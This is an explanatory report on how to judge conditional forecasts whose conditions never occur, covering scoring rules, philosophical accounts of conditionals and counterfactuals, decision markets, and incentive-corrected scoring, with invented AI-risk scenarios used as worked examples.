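# Judging the reasoning behind conditional forecasts whose conditions never occur

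## What is a conditional forecast, and why can it go unscored?

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome supposing that some condition holds, such as "If it rains today, there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow." People make such forecasts all the time without writing them down. Ought, a research organisation that posted a series of conditional questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus, remarked that every decision involves one. Someone considering a new office, for example, is guessing how long the staff will spend commuting if the company moves. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence also use conditional forecasts because the outcomes they worry about are decades away, and it is easier to think about those outcomes through nearer events that would make them more or less likely.

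If the condition fails, though, nobody ever finds out how good the forecast was.

An invented example will fix the terms. Let the condition, c, be that before 2035 an AI system slips out of its developer's control and runs for a month on computers the developer doesn't own. (Logicians call the condition the antecedent.) Let the outcome, U, be human extinction caused by AI before 2100. An outcome like U, the long-run matter that a whole set of conditional forecasts is about, is the ultimate question. Suppose a forecaster gives c a 20% chance, and puts U at 10% if c happens and at 2% if it doesn't. The 10% and the 2% are conditional probabilities, and the standard definition is

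P(U | c) = P(U and c) / P(c).

P(U | c) is the share of futures with c, weighted by how likely they are, in which U also happens. Here the forecaster must give c and U a 2% chance of both happening, since 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10. Together with the 20% chance of c, the two conditional forecasts imply an overall forecast for U of 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.036, or 3.6%.

The definition does not require c to cause U. The forecaster might raise the probability to 10% because an escaped system could do great harm, or because an escape would be a sign that developers are generally careless. Ought included the same caution with its questions, noting that a pair of conditional forecasts gives some information about an event's effect, but that it is hard to tell where the causality comes from.

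Each way the condition could turn out, together with the forecast for that case, is a branch. The example has two. Add a second condition, say that the United States and China sign a treaty limiting the largest AI systems before 2040, and there are four: escape and treaty, escape and no treaty, and so on. A diagram of conditions leading to an ultimate question, with a probability on each branch, is a conditional tree. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, who used such trees to interview AI experts for the Forecasting Research Institute, describe them as simplified Bayesian networks, a Bayesian network being a map of which events bear on the probability of which others. Their illustration is medical. Learning that someone is vaccinated halves the chance that the person is infected, and learning next that the person was exposed multiplies it by 3.5. (The numbers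 are made up.)

Conditional forecasts can be useful even to someone who only wants a probability for U, partly because making them may change that probability. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes an expert who first puts U at about 10%, then estimates the probability of one related event and of U with and without it, and finds that these estimates together imply 13%. Conditional forecasts also let two people who disagree about U compare their trees and see where their estimates differ.

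### How a forecast earns a score

The best-known scoring formula comes from the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a scheme that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they thought. For each possible result, he squared the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for the result that occurred, 0 for the others), then added up the squares. A forecast of 90% for rain, followed by rain, scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Brier's example has ten real forecasts of rain with an average score of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Many later users count only the square for the event itself, which halves these scores and makes 1 the worst possible.

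The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The best possible score is 0, and all others are negative. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecast of 99% scores −0.01 if the event happens and −4.6 if it doesn't. The log score therefore penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and a forecast of 0% for something that happens scores minus infinity.

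Both formulas are proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition: a scoring rule is proper if forecasters can never expect a better score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe, and strictly proper if any other report makes the expected score worse. Some simple rules are not proper. For example, a rule could set the score equal to the probability given to the correct answer. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest forecast of 1/6 has an expected score of about 0.72, but a forecaster who believes 1/6 and reports 5% can expect 0.80. Under the log score, the honest forecast has the better expected score, −0.45 against −0.54.

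Even a proper scoring rule can score a conditional forecast only after the condition has occurred and the outcome is known.

### What happens when the condition fails

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, analyzed conditional statements as bets. Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, translates a 1928 manuscript in which de Finetti imagines someone who bets that a coin will show heads if he throws it, and then doesn't throw it. In textbook logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the man's statement was true, but he still can't claim his winnings. De Finetti concluded that such a statement needs a third value besides true and false, which he called "insignificant" and later "indeterminate". In lectures in 1932 he used the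 example of a football match where the parties agree that a draw voids the bet, so they are betting on which side wins if either does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to make a called-off bet from two ordinary ones. Suppose team A has a 45% chance of winning and the chance of a draw is 25%, so A's chance of winning if there is no draw is 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%. A buyer can pay the fair price of 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A wins, and the fair price of 15 cents for a second ticket that pays 60 cents if the match is drawn. The total price is 60 cents, which matches the conditional probability. The tickets return $1 if A wins, nothing if A loses, and 60 cents if the match is drawn. If the buyer had thought A much weaker and paid 30 cents for a bet on the same terms, a draw would have returned 30 cents. Because a draw always refunds the price paid,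 it gives no evidence about which price was sensible.

Forecasting platforms follow the same practice without the money. On Metaculus, a conditional pair joins two existing yes/no questions, a parent (the condition) and a child (the outcome). Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves Yes and another if it resolves No. Once the parent's answer is known, the platform annuls the forecast that assumed the opposite. In its example, the parent asks whether it will rain today and the child asks whether it will rain tomorrow. It rains today, so the "if No" forecast is annulled without a score. The next day is dry, and the "if Yes" forecast is scored as usual. Metaculus has labeled annulled questions separately since April 2023. Before that, it labeled them "Ambiguous", even when it was clear that the condition had not been met. It now keeps that label for questions where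 nobody can establish what happened.

A pair from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) has real forecasts in it. The parent asked whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would have 5% of the search market by March 2024, and the child whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be below $1 trillion by 2025. The community's forecast for the fall was 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it didn't. Suppose, as the announcement does, that Bing falls short and Alphabet's value drops anyway. Then the 44% earns a log score of about −0.82, and the 56% earns nothing. A forecaster who had put 1% or 99% in its place would also have earned nothing. (What that does to people's incentives is a separate matter, and comes up later.)

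### How quickly the scores run out

A conditional pair contains one forecast that assumes a condition occurs and one that assumes it doesn't, so one of the two will go unscored. That loss is tolerable, and it stays at half as long as each condition has its own separate pair. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public question series based on the Forecasting Research Institute's study, uses this structure. It contains the ultimate question, four nearer-term indicators, and four conditional pairs, each linking one indicator to the ultimate question. Four of the eight conditional forecasts will therefore go unscored.

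Separate pairs don't cover combinations of conditions, which are the point of a tree. Four yes/no conditions can turn out in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways. At most one of these sixteen scenarios can happen, and an ambiguous answer to any of the four questions can leave it unclear which one did. A forecaster who fills in the whole tree gives a probability for U in every scenario, and at least fifteen of those forecasts will never be scored. Most forecasts of the conditions themselves will go unscored too. If each condition gets a probability for every way the earlier ones might have gone, that adds 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 forecasts, making 31 in all. Events follow only one path through the tree, so at most five of the 31 can be scored, one for each condition and one for U. With ten conditions there are 1,024 scenarios, and at least 1,023 of the forecasts for U will never be scored.

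A branch can be scored only if its conditions come true, so unlikely branches tend to go unscored. McCaslin and colleagues asked their interviewees for indicator events with at least a 10% chance of happening. For an event at 10%, the "if yes" forecast goes unscored nine times in ten. A branch that needs four events in a row, each with a 20% chance given the ones before it, has a 1 in 625 chance of being scored. In a tree about AI risk, the branch that matters most may well be one like this, where several warning signs have appeared and somebody has to decide what to do.

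### Two kinds of silence

A forecast on a tree like this can go unscored because its condition failed, or because the condition held but the outcome is still too far off. If an AI system does escape in 2034, for example, a forecaster who said "10% if that happens" will still have to wait until 2100 for a score. The Metaculus series closes on July 1, 2100. The study's indicator questions begin to resolve in 2030, which will help settle the conditions but not U.

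Extinction complicates the second problem. The series defines U as AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, and if that happens, presumably no one will be left to score the forecasts. They can be scored only if U doesn't happen, in which case whoever gave it the lowest probability gets the best score. Even a complete record would therefore reward the most optimistic forecaster without testing whether that confidence was justified.

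If a forecast can't be scored yet because its outcome is far off, we can wait or ask about a nearer outcome. Neither helps if the forecast's condition turns out false. In the rain example, every relevant fact is known by the following evening, but the "if No" forecast is still untested. AI-risk trees have both problems. This report is about unrealised branches, whose conditions turned out false.

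When a condition never occurs, the forecast has no outcome to be scored against, but the reasoning behind it can still be judged. A score only measures the accuracy of the number. Someone who gives a die a 1/6 chance of landing on six gets a log score of −1.8 if it does, despite having made no mistake, which is why Metaculus warns that scores on single questions mean little and only many together are interesting. The number also doesn't show how the forecaster reached it. A forecaster may arrive at 10% through a careful argument about how often safeguards fail or by copying a neighbour. As Metaculus noted when it introduced conditional pairs, two forecasters could agree about Bing's market share and about Alphabet's value but have very different ideas of how the two are connected. Judging those ideas requires someone to get them written down first, and Molly observes that bare numbers are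 easy to collect but that it is hard to get people to spell out the thinking behind them.

Researchers can judge that reasoning in several ways without the missing outcome. The most direct is to score the same forecaster on the branches that did occur and hope that the skill carries over. They can also examine which conditions a forecaster treats as cruxes, meaning conditions whose answers would noticeably change the forecast for U, and how much change the forecaster expects from each. They can use probability theory to check whether the conditional forecasts are consistent with the unconditional ones, as the 10%, the 2% and the 3.6% were above. Where a condition does come true, they can compare what people said they would believe with what they then believed. They can also read the rationale, the written reasons behind a number, or ask other forecasters to judge it. In a simulated world,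 they can run every branch, including those that would not have happened in real history. All of these methods assume that a forecast about a branch that never happened can be right or wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether it can.

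## Is there a correct answer about a branch that never happened?

Suppose no AI system has escaped from its developer by 2035. One forecaster had put the risk of human extinction at 10% if a system escaped, and a colleague thinks this was too high. The colleague might mean that the evidence at the time didn't support the forecaster's conditional credence, or degree of belief in extinction given an escape. Or the colleague might be making a counterfactual claim, that if a system had escaped in 2034, the risk of extinction would have been below 10%. The complaint might also be about cause and effect, for example that deliberately releasing a system wouldn't have raised the risk to 10%. This treats the 10% as an interventional forecast, which is a forecast of what follows if someone brings the condition about from outside.

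These questions are easy to confuse because they are worded almost the same way in English, but they can have different answers even when everyone agrees on the facts.

### A pause that nobody ordered

In another invented example, there is a 30% chance that AI development is about to become very dangerous. A government, which will know more about the danger when it decides than forecasters do today, pauses development with probability 60% if the danger is high and 10% if it is low. A pause halves the chance of serious harm, from 20% to 10% if the danger is high and from 2% to 1% if it is low.

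How likely is harm if there is a pause? Pauses happen 25% of the time (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10), and the danger is high in 72% of those cases (0.18 / 0.25), so

P(harm | pause) = 0.72 × 10% + 0.28 × 1% = 7.5%.

When governments don't pause, the danger is high only 16% of the time, and the chance of harm is 0.16 × 20% + 0.84 × 2% = 4.9%. Harm is therefore more likely with a pause than without one, even though every pause halves the chance of harm, because governments mostly pause when the danger looks high.

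If someone imposes a pause regardless of the danger, the pause is not evidence about the danger. The probability that the danger is high therefore stays at 30%, and the chance of harm is 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 1% = 3.7%. If someone rules out a pause regardless of the danger, the chance of harm is 7.4%. Statisticians write the 3.7% as P(harm | do(pause)), where "do" marks a condition that someone brings about. The ordinary P(harm | pause) is the observational reading, where the forecaster only learns that a pause has happened.

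The counterfactual gives another number. Suppose the government never pauses, and someone asks afterwards how likely harm would have been if it had. The lack of a pause is evidence that the danger was low, so the answer is 0.16 × 10% + 0.84 × 1% = 2.4%.

A forecaster can thus correctly give 7.5%, 3.7% or 2.4% for the same branch, depending on the question. A judge who compared the 7.5% with the 2.4% would think the forecaster had exaggerated threefold, even though the arithmetic was correct. Ordinary scoring rewards the 7.5%, because that is how often harm follows the pauses that do happen.

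### Bets that are off

De Finetti treated a conditional forecast as a bet that is called off if the condition fails. The American philosopher Ernest Adams reached a similar view in the 1960s. Adams' Thesis is that an if-then statement is acceptable to the degree that its second part is probable given its first. Someone who says "if a system escapes, we'll survive" is expressing a high P(survival | escape), not reporting a fact that could hold without an escape. On this view, a forecast whose condition never occurs can't turn out wrong. A judge can still criticise it, without knowing what would have happened, if the forecaster ignored evidence or gave a number that contradicts their other probabilities.

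The forecaster's 10% can't, in general, be their confidence in a hidden fact, "if c then U", that is true or false even when c fails. The American philosopher David Lewis proved this in 1976. To outline the proof, call the supposed fact F, and suppose that its probability equals P(U | c) for every coherent forecaster, including one who has just learned something new.

- A forecaster who learns that U is true must give U probability 1 whether or not c holds. So P(U | c) is 1, and F must have probability 1 too.
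- A forecaster who learns that U is false must, by the same reasoning, give F probability 0.
- Before learning either, the forecaster's probability for F has to be the average of these, weighted by how likely U is: P(F) = 1 × P(U) + 0 × P(not U) = P(U).

But P(F) was supposed to equal P(U | c). So P(U | c) = P(U), which means the condition doesn't change the probability of the outcome. In the escape example, 10% would have to equal 3.6%. Philosophers call this a triviality result, because the hidden fact could exist only if no condition ever changed the probability of any outcome.

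The proof assumes that F is an ordinary true-or-false proposition and that F stays the same when the forecaster learns something. Some philosophers avoid the proof's conclusion by letting F depend on the speaker's beliefs. De Finetti's third truth value also avoids it, because the averaging step no longer works. Neither approach gives a judge a single fact to mark every forecaster against.

The main problem for de Finetti and Adams is that the outcome of a bet nobody made is sometimes obvious. Suppose a woman declines to bet on a coin, somebody else tosses it anyway, and it lands heads. Almost everyone agrees that she would have won if she had bet on heads. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington accounts for this by treating counterfactuals as expressing a different conditional probability from the one in Adams' Thesis. Hájek (2014) illustrates the difference with a well-known pair of sentences.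 "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, then someone else did" sounds right, because somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, then someone else would have" suggests a conspiracy. On Edgington's account, the second sentence typically expresses a view about how likely the outcome was, rather than what the speaker would now believe on learning that Oswald was innocent.

The grammar of conditional forecasts changes in the same way. Before the deadline, the forecaster says "if a system escapes". Afterwards, people say "if a system had escaped" and may not notice that the question has changed.

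### What would have happened

Robert Stalnaker and Lewis gave counterfactuals truth conditions using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Roughly, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C holds in the worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. On this account, a forecast about a branch that never happened can be false. Someone who was sure that an escape would lead to extinction was wrong if humanity survives in the most similar worlds with an escape.

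It is hard to decide which worlds are nearest. The world most like ours in which a system escapes in 2034 may be one where an engineer at a careful company makes a single mistake. A forecaster who said 10% might have thought an escape would be a sign of carelessness throughout the industry, and the nearest-world test ignores that part of the reasoning. Alan Hájek, a philosopher at the Australian National University, goes further in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, arguing that the appeals to both "the most" and "similar" have structural problems.

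Chance causes a separate problem. Stalnaker imagined Tweedledee and Tweedledum arguing about a fair coin, one saying heads and the other tails. In one story, they toss the coin and a thief takes it before they can look. One of them is right, though they'll never know which. In the other, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker concluded that in that case neither is right unless some further fact settles it. Hájek argues in *Most Counterfactuals are False* that both are wrong, because there is no particular way a chancy process would have turned out, so any claim that it would have turned out one way is false.

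*Most Counterfactuals are False* (2007), a blog post named after Hájek's paper, reduces the argument to two steps. If a coin might have landed tails, it's false that it would have landed heads. Any chance of tails, however small, means the coin might have landed tails. Quantum mechanics seems to give nearly every physical process a tiny chance of a bizarre outcome, so even "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false. Hájek concludes that most of the counterfactuals people utter are false, although many are reasonable to say.

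Hájek argues that a very high chance of heads isn't enough to make it true that a coin would land heads. Suppose a coin with a one-in-a-million chance of tails were tossed 100 million times. If a very high chance were enough, the first toss would land heads, and so would each of the others. Together, these claims imply that every toss would land heads, but the chance of that is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, and the expected number of tails is 100. So either a high chance isn't enough for a "would", or we can't always infer that two things would both happen from the fact that each would. Hájek finds the second option much harder to accept.

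Other philosophers reply that people who talk about jumping implicitly set aside freak quantum events, and that what they say is true in that context. Hájek answers one version of this reply in *Counterfactual scepticism and antecedent-contextualism*. A bolder reply, associated with H. Orri Stefánsson among others, is that there is always a fact about what would have happened, even for a coin that nobody tossed. Hájek calls this position "counterfactism" and rejects it. If it is true, every unrealised branch has an outcome, and in principle someone could score the forecast like any other, but only with access to facts that leave no trace in the actual world.

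Hájek's conclusion still allows forecasts stated as probabilities. It rules out flat statements on both sides, such as "the escaped system would have killed everyone" and "the developer would have shut it down within hours". But Hájek says of the untossed coin that the circumstances can settle the chance of heads even though they don't settle the result. In the same way, "there would have been a 10% chance of extinction" can be true.

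Accounts based on chance are attractive because they allow a forecast about an unrealised branch to be wrong. Leitgeb (2012) gives counterfactuals truth conditions in terms of probability, so a "would" claim can be true without the outcome being certain. If the objective chances these accounts need exist, a forecaster who said 10% when the chance was 30% was off by 20 percentage points, even though the condition never occurred. Leitgeb also distinguishes the degree of belief someone reaches by supposing the condition from their degree of belief that the counterfactual is true, and uses a new triviality result to show that the two can't always agree.

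The argument from 100 million tosses is one objection to counting a high chance as enough for a "would". A more practical worry is that nobody can observe the chance. People can toss a coin again, or toss others like it, but they can't repeat an escape by an advanced AI system in 2034, and "an escape" covers many different events with different chances of disaster. A judge who says the chance was 30% is making another forecast, and would have to defend it with the same kinds of evidence.

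Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use the interventional reading to define correctness for untested branches. They call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it matches the true probability under every condition that has some chance of occurring, and counterfactually correct if it matches under the conditions that have no chance. A pause that had a 25% chance and didn't happen falls under the observational definition. In their simplified example, there will be many Covid cases without social distancing and few with it, and a government picks whichever option has the better forecast. The correct forecast leads it to choose distancing, so nobody tests the prediction of many cases without it. A forecaster who had predicted a 60% chance of many cases without distancing, when the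 true probability was 100%, would have led the government to the same choice and looked just as good.

### Can conditional markets guide decisions?

The gap between 7.5% and 3.7% matters greatly to anyone who wants to choose policies using conditional forecasts. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed since 1996 that organisations do this with betting markets. Traders bet on an outcome in two markets. One refunds their bets unless the organisation takes a certain decision, and the other refunds them if it does. Comparing the two prices is supposed to show which choice is better, and Hanson calls government by this method futarchy. If traders expected the government in the pause example to act on its own private knowledge, they would price harm at 7.5% with a pause and 4.9% without. Anyone who took those prices as advice would reject a policy that halves the harm.

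Hanson listed this problem as "decision selection bias" in the slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, but critics think it is worse than he allows. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight imagines Tesla's board using markets to decide whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders think a new chief executive would be slightly better for the share price, but they have also heard a rumour that the board's chair hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she might go on to wreck the company as well. The price conditional on firing him therefore falls, even though firing him would help.

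Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve this. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Whichever coin has the higher price when the market closes is flipped. A contract on that coin pays $1 if it lands heads, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund. Coin A is the better choice because it is slightly more likely to land heads. But if traders expect to learn the truth about coin B before the close, a contract on B is worth nearly $1, because they'll collect if it is the heads coin and get a refund if it is the tails coin. Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, ran this as a real market, and traders bid B far above A before the truth came out.

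In reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (Hanson, 2025) accepts that the prices in such cases are badly biased and should not be taken at face value. Hanson attributes the bias to a sequence in which traders set the price, new information arrives, and someone then decides. The remedy is to avoid that sequence by letting insiders trade and by running the market just before the decision, with "wait" as one of the options. The pause example supports this, because traders who knew as much as the government would price harm at 10% with a pause and 20% without, or at 1% and 2%, and the pause would look better either way.

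A commenter on Dynomight's essay gave a narrower defence of markets, using the example of a market on cancer treatments that includes "cut off the left leg". There is a 1% chance that scans will show this to be the best treatment, so traders can safely bid up its price, expecting a refund. The price of an unlikely option is therefore unreliable. But the traders would sell if their bids were about to make the doctors cut off the leg, so the market may still rank the best option first. This helps little with judging unrealised branches, because the prices that need checking are those of the unlikely options.

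Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can make traders always bid what they believe, as long as a low closing price cancels the bets. Suppose two traders agree that a coin's market has a 50% chance of closing high enough for the coin to be flipped, and that the coin then has a 70% chance of heads. If the market closes low, one of them thinks heads has a 40% chance and the other thinks 10%. Their overall estimates of the chance of heads are 55% and 40%, but they should pay the same price because they disagree only about cases where the bets are cancelled.

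Randomness offers a way around this. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* suggests making the decision at random 0.1% of the time and cancelling all bets the other 99.9% of the time. A random decision reveals nothing about the danger, so the prices estimate P(harm | do(pause)), and the decision-maker can use them freely when bets are cancelled. Commenters objected that traders won't tie up money, or do much research, for a bet that will almost certainly be refunded. The post's answer is to make the subsidy a thousand times larger when the bets stand, so that its expected cost hardly changes, and to insure against having to pay it.

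Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* presents the problem as rare overall and suggests the less demanding remedy of randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes the system would otherwise have accepted. A reader asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the decision having been random. In the pause example, they would. If the government cancels 5% of its pauses at random and every no-pause bet stands, the price of harm without a pause only rises from 4.9% to 5.0%. If the only no-pause bets that stand are those on cancelled pauses, the price is 15%, against 7.5% for the pauses that go ahead, so traders can see that a pause halves the risk.

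In January 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander proposed another workaround in *Mantic Monday*. In his example, Democrats would produce 3 points more growth than Republicans, but an oil strike would both raise growth and help Republicans win, so ordinary conditional markets would show a gap of only 1.4 points. Alexander would add a second set of markets to forecast the first set's prices on the day before the election. By then everyone will know about the oil, so the second set shows the full 3 points. For the pause, this works if the danger becomes public before the government decides. Today's forecast of the last price before the decision is then 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 1% = 3.7%. If the government keeps what it knows secret, the last price is still 7.5%. Alexander concedes that such hidden facts remain a problem.

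Hanson still defends the idea. In *My Best Idea* (2026), he says that its details need practical trials, some of which have begun in the last few years.

The remedies suit a company that can choose when to decide and is willing to randomize its decision. They are much less useful for a conditional tree about AI risk, where forecasters give their numbers decades ahead, new information arrives in the meantime, and the decisions are eventually made by governments that never agreed to any such scheme. Outside games in which researchers can impose a condition, the best available fix is probably to reword the question. It can ask how likely harm is if a lottery imposes a pause regardless of the danger, and a forecaster who understands the pause example will answer 3.7%. But no government is likely to hold that lottery, so this forecast would almost certainly go unscored too.

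## What does scoring only the branches that occur reveal?

The simplest way to judge someone who has filled in a conditional tree is to wait, score the branches that occur and ignore the rest. Metaculus does this with its conditional pairs, and people do something similar when they trust an expert about an unlikely event because the expert has been right about likely ones. This works only if forecasters have a reason to take care over branches that will probably never be scored, and if their skill on the scored branches carries over to the others.

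### What a careless forecast costs

Suppose a forecaster believes that U has probability q if c occurs, but reports r. Take the version of the Brier score that counts only the square for the event itself. The penalty is (1 − r)² if U happens and r² if it doesn't, so if c occurs, the expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The term q(1 − q) is the same whatever the forecaster reports, because someone who knows the right probability still doesn't know the outcome. The cost of reporting something other than q is (r − q)². An annulled forecast costs nothing, so if c has probability p, the expected cost of misreporting is

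p(r − q)².

The expected penalty is smallest when r equals q, so the rule is still proper. But if p is 3%, a forecast that is off by 20 percentage points adds only 0.03 × 0.2² = 0.0012 to it, compared with 0.04 on an ordinary question. A forecaster who can make the same improvement to either half of a conditional pair gains about 32 times as much by improving the "if No" half.

When only the branches that occur are scored, small outside motives can greatly distort forecasts on unlikely branches. Suppose a forecaster likes to be known for taking AI risk seriously, and values each percentage point added to the forecast as much as a 0.0001 improvement in Brier score. This forecaster does best by reporting q + 0.005/p, where q is their actual estimate and p is the probability that the branch occurs. That exaggerates the forecast by half a percentage point on an ordinary question, which is always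 scored, and by about 17 points on a branch with a 3% chance of occurring.

Switching to the log score doesn't help much. Someone who believes 10% and reports 30% can expect to lose 0.116 on an ordinary question, but only 0.0035 on a branch with a 3% chance of occurring. Only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% is still dangerous, because even a small chance of an infinite penalty makes the expected penalty infinite.

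### Restoring the incentive with a lottery

The formula p(r − q)² assumes that the forecast does not affect whether the condition occurs. When someone uses the forecasts to make a decision, forecasters may have an incentive to lie.

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who will hire one of two developers and runs a market on each one's chance of finishing a project on time. The markets pay experts for improving on the previous forecast. The forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B, but one expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. The manager is about to hire B, and the expert already agrees with B's forecast, so an honest report earns nothing. If the expert instead corrects A's forecast to 70% and lowers B's below that, the manager hires A, and the expert can expect a reward for the correction. Because B isn't hired,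 the manager voids the market on B and nobody discovers that the expert lied.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is for the manager to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to divide each score by the chance of the option that the manager ended up taking. The division cancels the p in the formula:

p × (1/p) × (r − q)² = (r − q)².

A branch with a 1% chance therefore needs a weight of 100. With these weights, the expert's expected score is the same as if the manager had hired both developers and watched both finish, so the expert gains nothing by steering the manager's choice.

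The lottery has to include every option. Suppose the manager will certainly not hire B, and two experts disagree only about B. Any given report then has the same expected score for both experts, so the best report for one is also the best for the other, and no scheme can strictly reward both for honesty. Chen, Kash and colleagues returned to the problem in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), where they compared the manager to an overworked teaching assistant who can mark only one question per exam. Students who know which questions the assistant usually picks will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and making the unlikely ones count for correspondingly more.

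Keeping forecasters honest this way means the manager must sometimes hire the developer who looks worse. The weights also make the scores erratic. If a branch with a 1% chance is chosen, a forecaster who gave 90% to something that didn't happen takes a penalty of 81 instead of 0.81, but 99 times out of 100 the same forecast earns no score. As the chance of choosing an option approaches zero, the manager's maximum possible payout grows without limit. Because of these problems, *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes using proxy forecasts to avoid the lottery. Chen and colleagues' own alternative is to ask a single expert to recommend an option. This needs no lottery, but it doesn't produce forecasts for the options the expert rejects.

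A company might choose between two suppliers by lot, but nobody will settle the conditions in an AI-risk tree that way, so there is no known probability to divide the score by. Tournament organisers could divide by an estimate instead. If forecasters can't affect the condition, any fixed weight leaves the scoring rule proper, and a poor estimate only makes the incentive too strong or too weak. A weight of 33 on a 3% branch would bring the expected penalty for a 20-point error back up to about 0.04.

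Weighting the scores can give forecasters a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help a judge afterwards, because a condition with a 3% chance still fails 97 times in 100. Collecting a hundred scores on branches with a 1% chance would take about 10,000 forecasts.

### Forecasts that steer the decision

Boeken and colleagues study the general case, in which a forecast can affect which condition occurs. In one of their examples, traffic jams are harder to predict on Route A than on Route B. A forecaster who announces a terrible jam on Route A sends all the drivers to Route B and is never penalized for the false alarm.

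Othman and Sandholm first analyzed this problem, and the following example is adapted from theirs. A decision-maker can choose an option with a 50% chance of success or one with a 25% chance, and takes whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster gets the 50% option chosen and has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who reports 20% for the better option and 25% for the worse one has an expected penalty of about 0.19. This second forecaster gets a better score with an accurate forecast for the chosen option, but the decision-maker has chosen the worse option.

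Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule that rewards accuracy can guarantee correct forecasts across all such situations. The proof relies on a decision-maker who picks the option whose result is hard to predict when the forecast is roughly correct, and the easy one otherwise. Forecasters then score better by being wrong, even about the option that is chosen. Giving every option some chance of being chosen doesn't avoid this result, because an ordinary rule, unlike Chen and colleagues' weighted one, doesn't adjust for that chance.

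They offer two solutions. One, for decision-makers who always choose the option with the best forecast, is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, plus a small bonus for accuracy. In the example, suppose the forecaster receives 1 for a success, plus 0.2 × (1 − the Brier penalty). An honest forecaster then earns 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65 on average, and one who lies earns 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between any two options, or lying might again earn more, so the decision-maker needs to know roughly how large that difference is. But any forecast for the rejected option earns the same if it leaves the choice unchanged, whether it is 0%, 25% or 49%. The scheme therefore leads to the right decision but doesn't make the forecast on the unrealised branch any more trustworthy.

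The other solution removes the reward for choosing easy questions. In the formula for the expected penalty, q(1 − q) is 0.25 for the 50% option and 0.19 for the 25% option, so the forecaster gains by steering the choice toward the 25% option. If the same choice comes up many times, a judge can estimate q(1 − q) from the results and subtract it. This leaves only the forecaster's own error, (r − q)², so an accurate forecast gets the same score on either option. For yes/no outcomes, the estimate needs at least two results under every condition, which is easy to arrange for daily traffic forecasts but impossible for an event that can happen only once.

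Steering is a concern for AI risk, even though few forecasters can bring about an escape or a treaty by predicting its effects, because forecasts of disaster are supposed to make people act. If developers read that an escape would carry a 10% risk of extinction and tighten their security, they make it less likely that anyone will ever test the 10%. If nobody acts on the forecasts, the ordinary scoring rules are still proper and the remaining problem is the weak incentive.

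### Does skill on one branch carry over to another?

Even conscientious forecasters who take equal care on every branch are scored on an unrepresentative sample, mostly branches where the world goes on much as expected. When condition c has only a 3% chance, the forecast for U without c is also nearly the same as the overall forecast for U, so a forecaster can do well on it without having thought about c.

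A good record on realised branches is evidence about the unrealised ones if similar knowledge was available for both, and if the circumstances that made some branches come true didn't also inflate the forecaster's scores. Forecasts about rain meet these requirements fairly well, because it rains on some days and not on others, so both branches collect many scores within a year. Chen and colleagues' lottery would meet them too, because a random draw is unrelated to the quality of anyone's forecasts.

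Trees about AI risk are much less suitable. A forecaster can base the "no escape" branch on years of experience with AI systems that didn't escape, while the "escape" branch depends mostly on argument. Scoring only the branches that occur can also flatter a forecaster who underrates every risk from AI. If the warning signs never appear, that forecaster will look good, and all the branches that begin with a warning sign will go unscored. Researchers can directly check whether accuracy on realised branches predicts accuracy on the others only where they can play out both, as in the simulated worlds discussed later.

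Much worse distortions arise when people choose which forecasts to examine based on the outcome. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if forecasters face scrutiny only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a good strategy. They mention the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison over the failure to warn the public. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015.

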